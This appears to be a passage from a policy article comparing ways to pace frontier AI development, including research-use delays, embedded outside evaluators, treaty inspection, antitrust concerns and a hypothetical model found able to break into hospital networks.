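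The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies release a new model but barring them from using it for AI research until about nine months after they finish training it. The public would usually see a model before its developer used it to build the next one. The rule would slow progress most if AI turned out to be very good at improving AI, and would have little effect if it didn't, which might make it acceptable to sceptics. Researchers could still try any method, but with help only from older models. Auditors would have to judge when a model was being used for AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some practice.

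### Evaluators inside companies

Enforcing most of these limits requires someone who can see what a company is doing. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

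Outside evaluators don't limit anything by themselves, but they could discover a problem during training, long before a test of the finished model. They also leave companies free to choose their methods, though a company with an unusual secret method may be especially reluctant to let them see it.

Anthropic committed in September to giving evaluators employee-like access and had begun working with them by November, as Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators invited by a company can't get full access, inspectors sent by a rival state will find it much harder to get.

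AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site treaty inspectors with the legal right to question employees and examine hardware could make a secret training run extremely difficult. The AI Futures Project is more cautious about the international case. It expects the United States and China to take longer to agree on auditors, and to need checks built into the hardware because a government can interfere with its own data centres in ways that a company probably wouldn't. It still thinks an international agreement is worth pursuing because it could gain years or decades, while American limits alone might gain only about a year before China caught up.

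Antitrust law also affects the choice between these tools. Holland & Knight point out that a company can invite evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. But an agreement among competitors to slow down could count as an illegal restriction of output in the United States, whatever its purpose. A treaty could largely avoid this problem if each government imposed the limit by law.

### A dangerous ability in a legal model

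Suppose a medium-sized company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the strictest proposed cap, and sells access to it online. A month later, a university team finds that the model can break into hospital computer networks. The table shows what the parties to a treaty could do under each rule if it were the treaty's only one.

| Rule | What the parties could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Nothing about this model; they could lower the cap for later ones | At once with an emergency power like MIRI's; otherwise probably a year or more |
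| Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s | Nothing, unless the company ran about 15 million copies | No action available |
| Capability limit | Stop its use and further development | Days, if the treaty already covers this ability; otherwise only after they add it |
| Limit on research share | Nothing about this model; they could reduce research on its successor | The next disclosure, perhaps two weeks, if they have the power to change the share |
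| Delay before release | Nothing now, unless they can also recall a model | Before release, a hold of up to 30 days on the American model |
| Outside evaluators | Learn about the ability, possibly during training | As soon as the evaluators notice; stopping the model takes another power |

Only the capability limit deals directly with the ability the university found. How quickly it can be applied depends on whether the drafters anticipated attacks on computer networks. A broad clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion could cover abilities they had not foreseen, but the parties might then disagree about whether this model was dangerous enough to be covered.

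The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models suggests that a government can also use a general power over deployment to withdraw a model quickly. It can do this easily only when the company is based in its own country. For example, the American government would depend on the Chinese government to switch off a Chinese company's model that had American customers.

Evaluators might have found the problem before anyone could buy access, but a company of this size might not employ any. Renting chips for its training run would cost about $500,000 at MIRI's price, and a permanent team of evaluators could easily cost more than that each year. Proposals that apply only to frontier companies would also exclude a company this small. A cheaper rule would require such developers to run one short test for the most dangerous abilities before release.

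That test would matter even more if the company published the model's weights instead of selling access. Anyone could then keep a copy, and none of the six rules provides a way to recover it.
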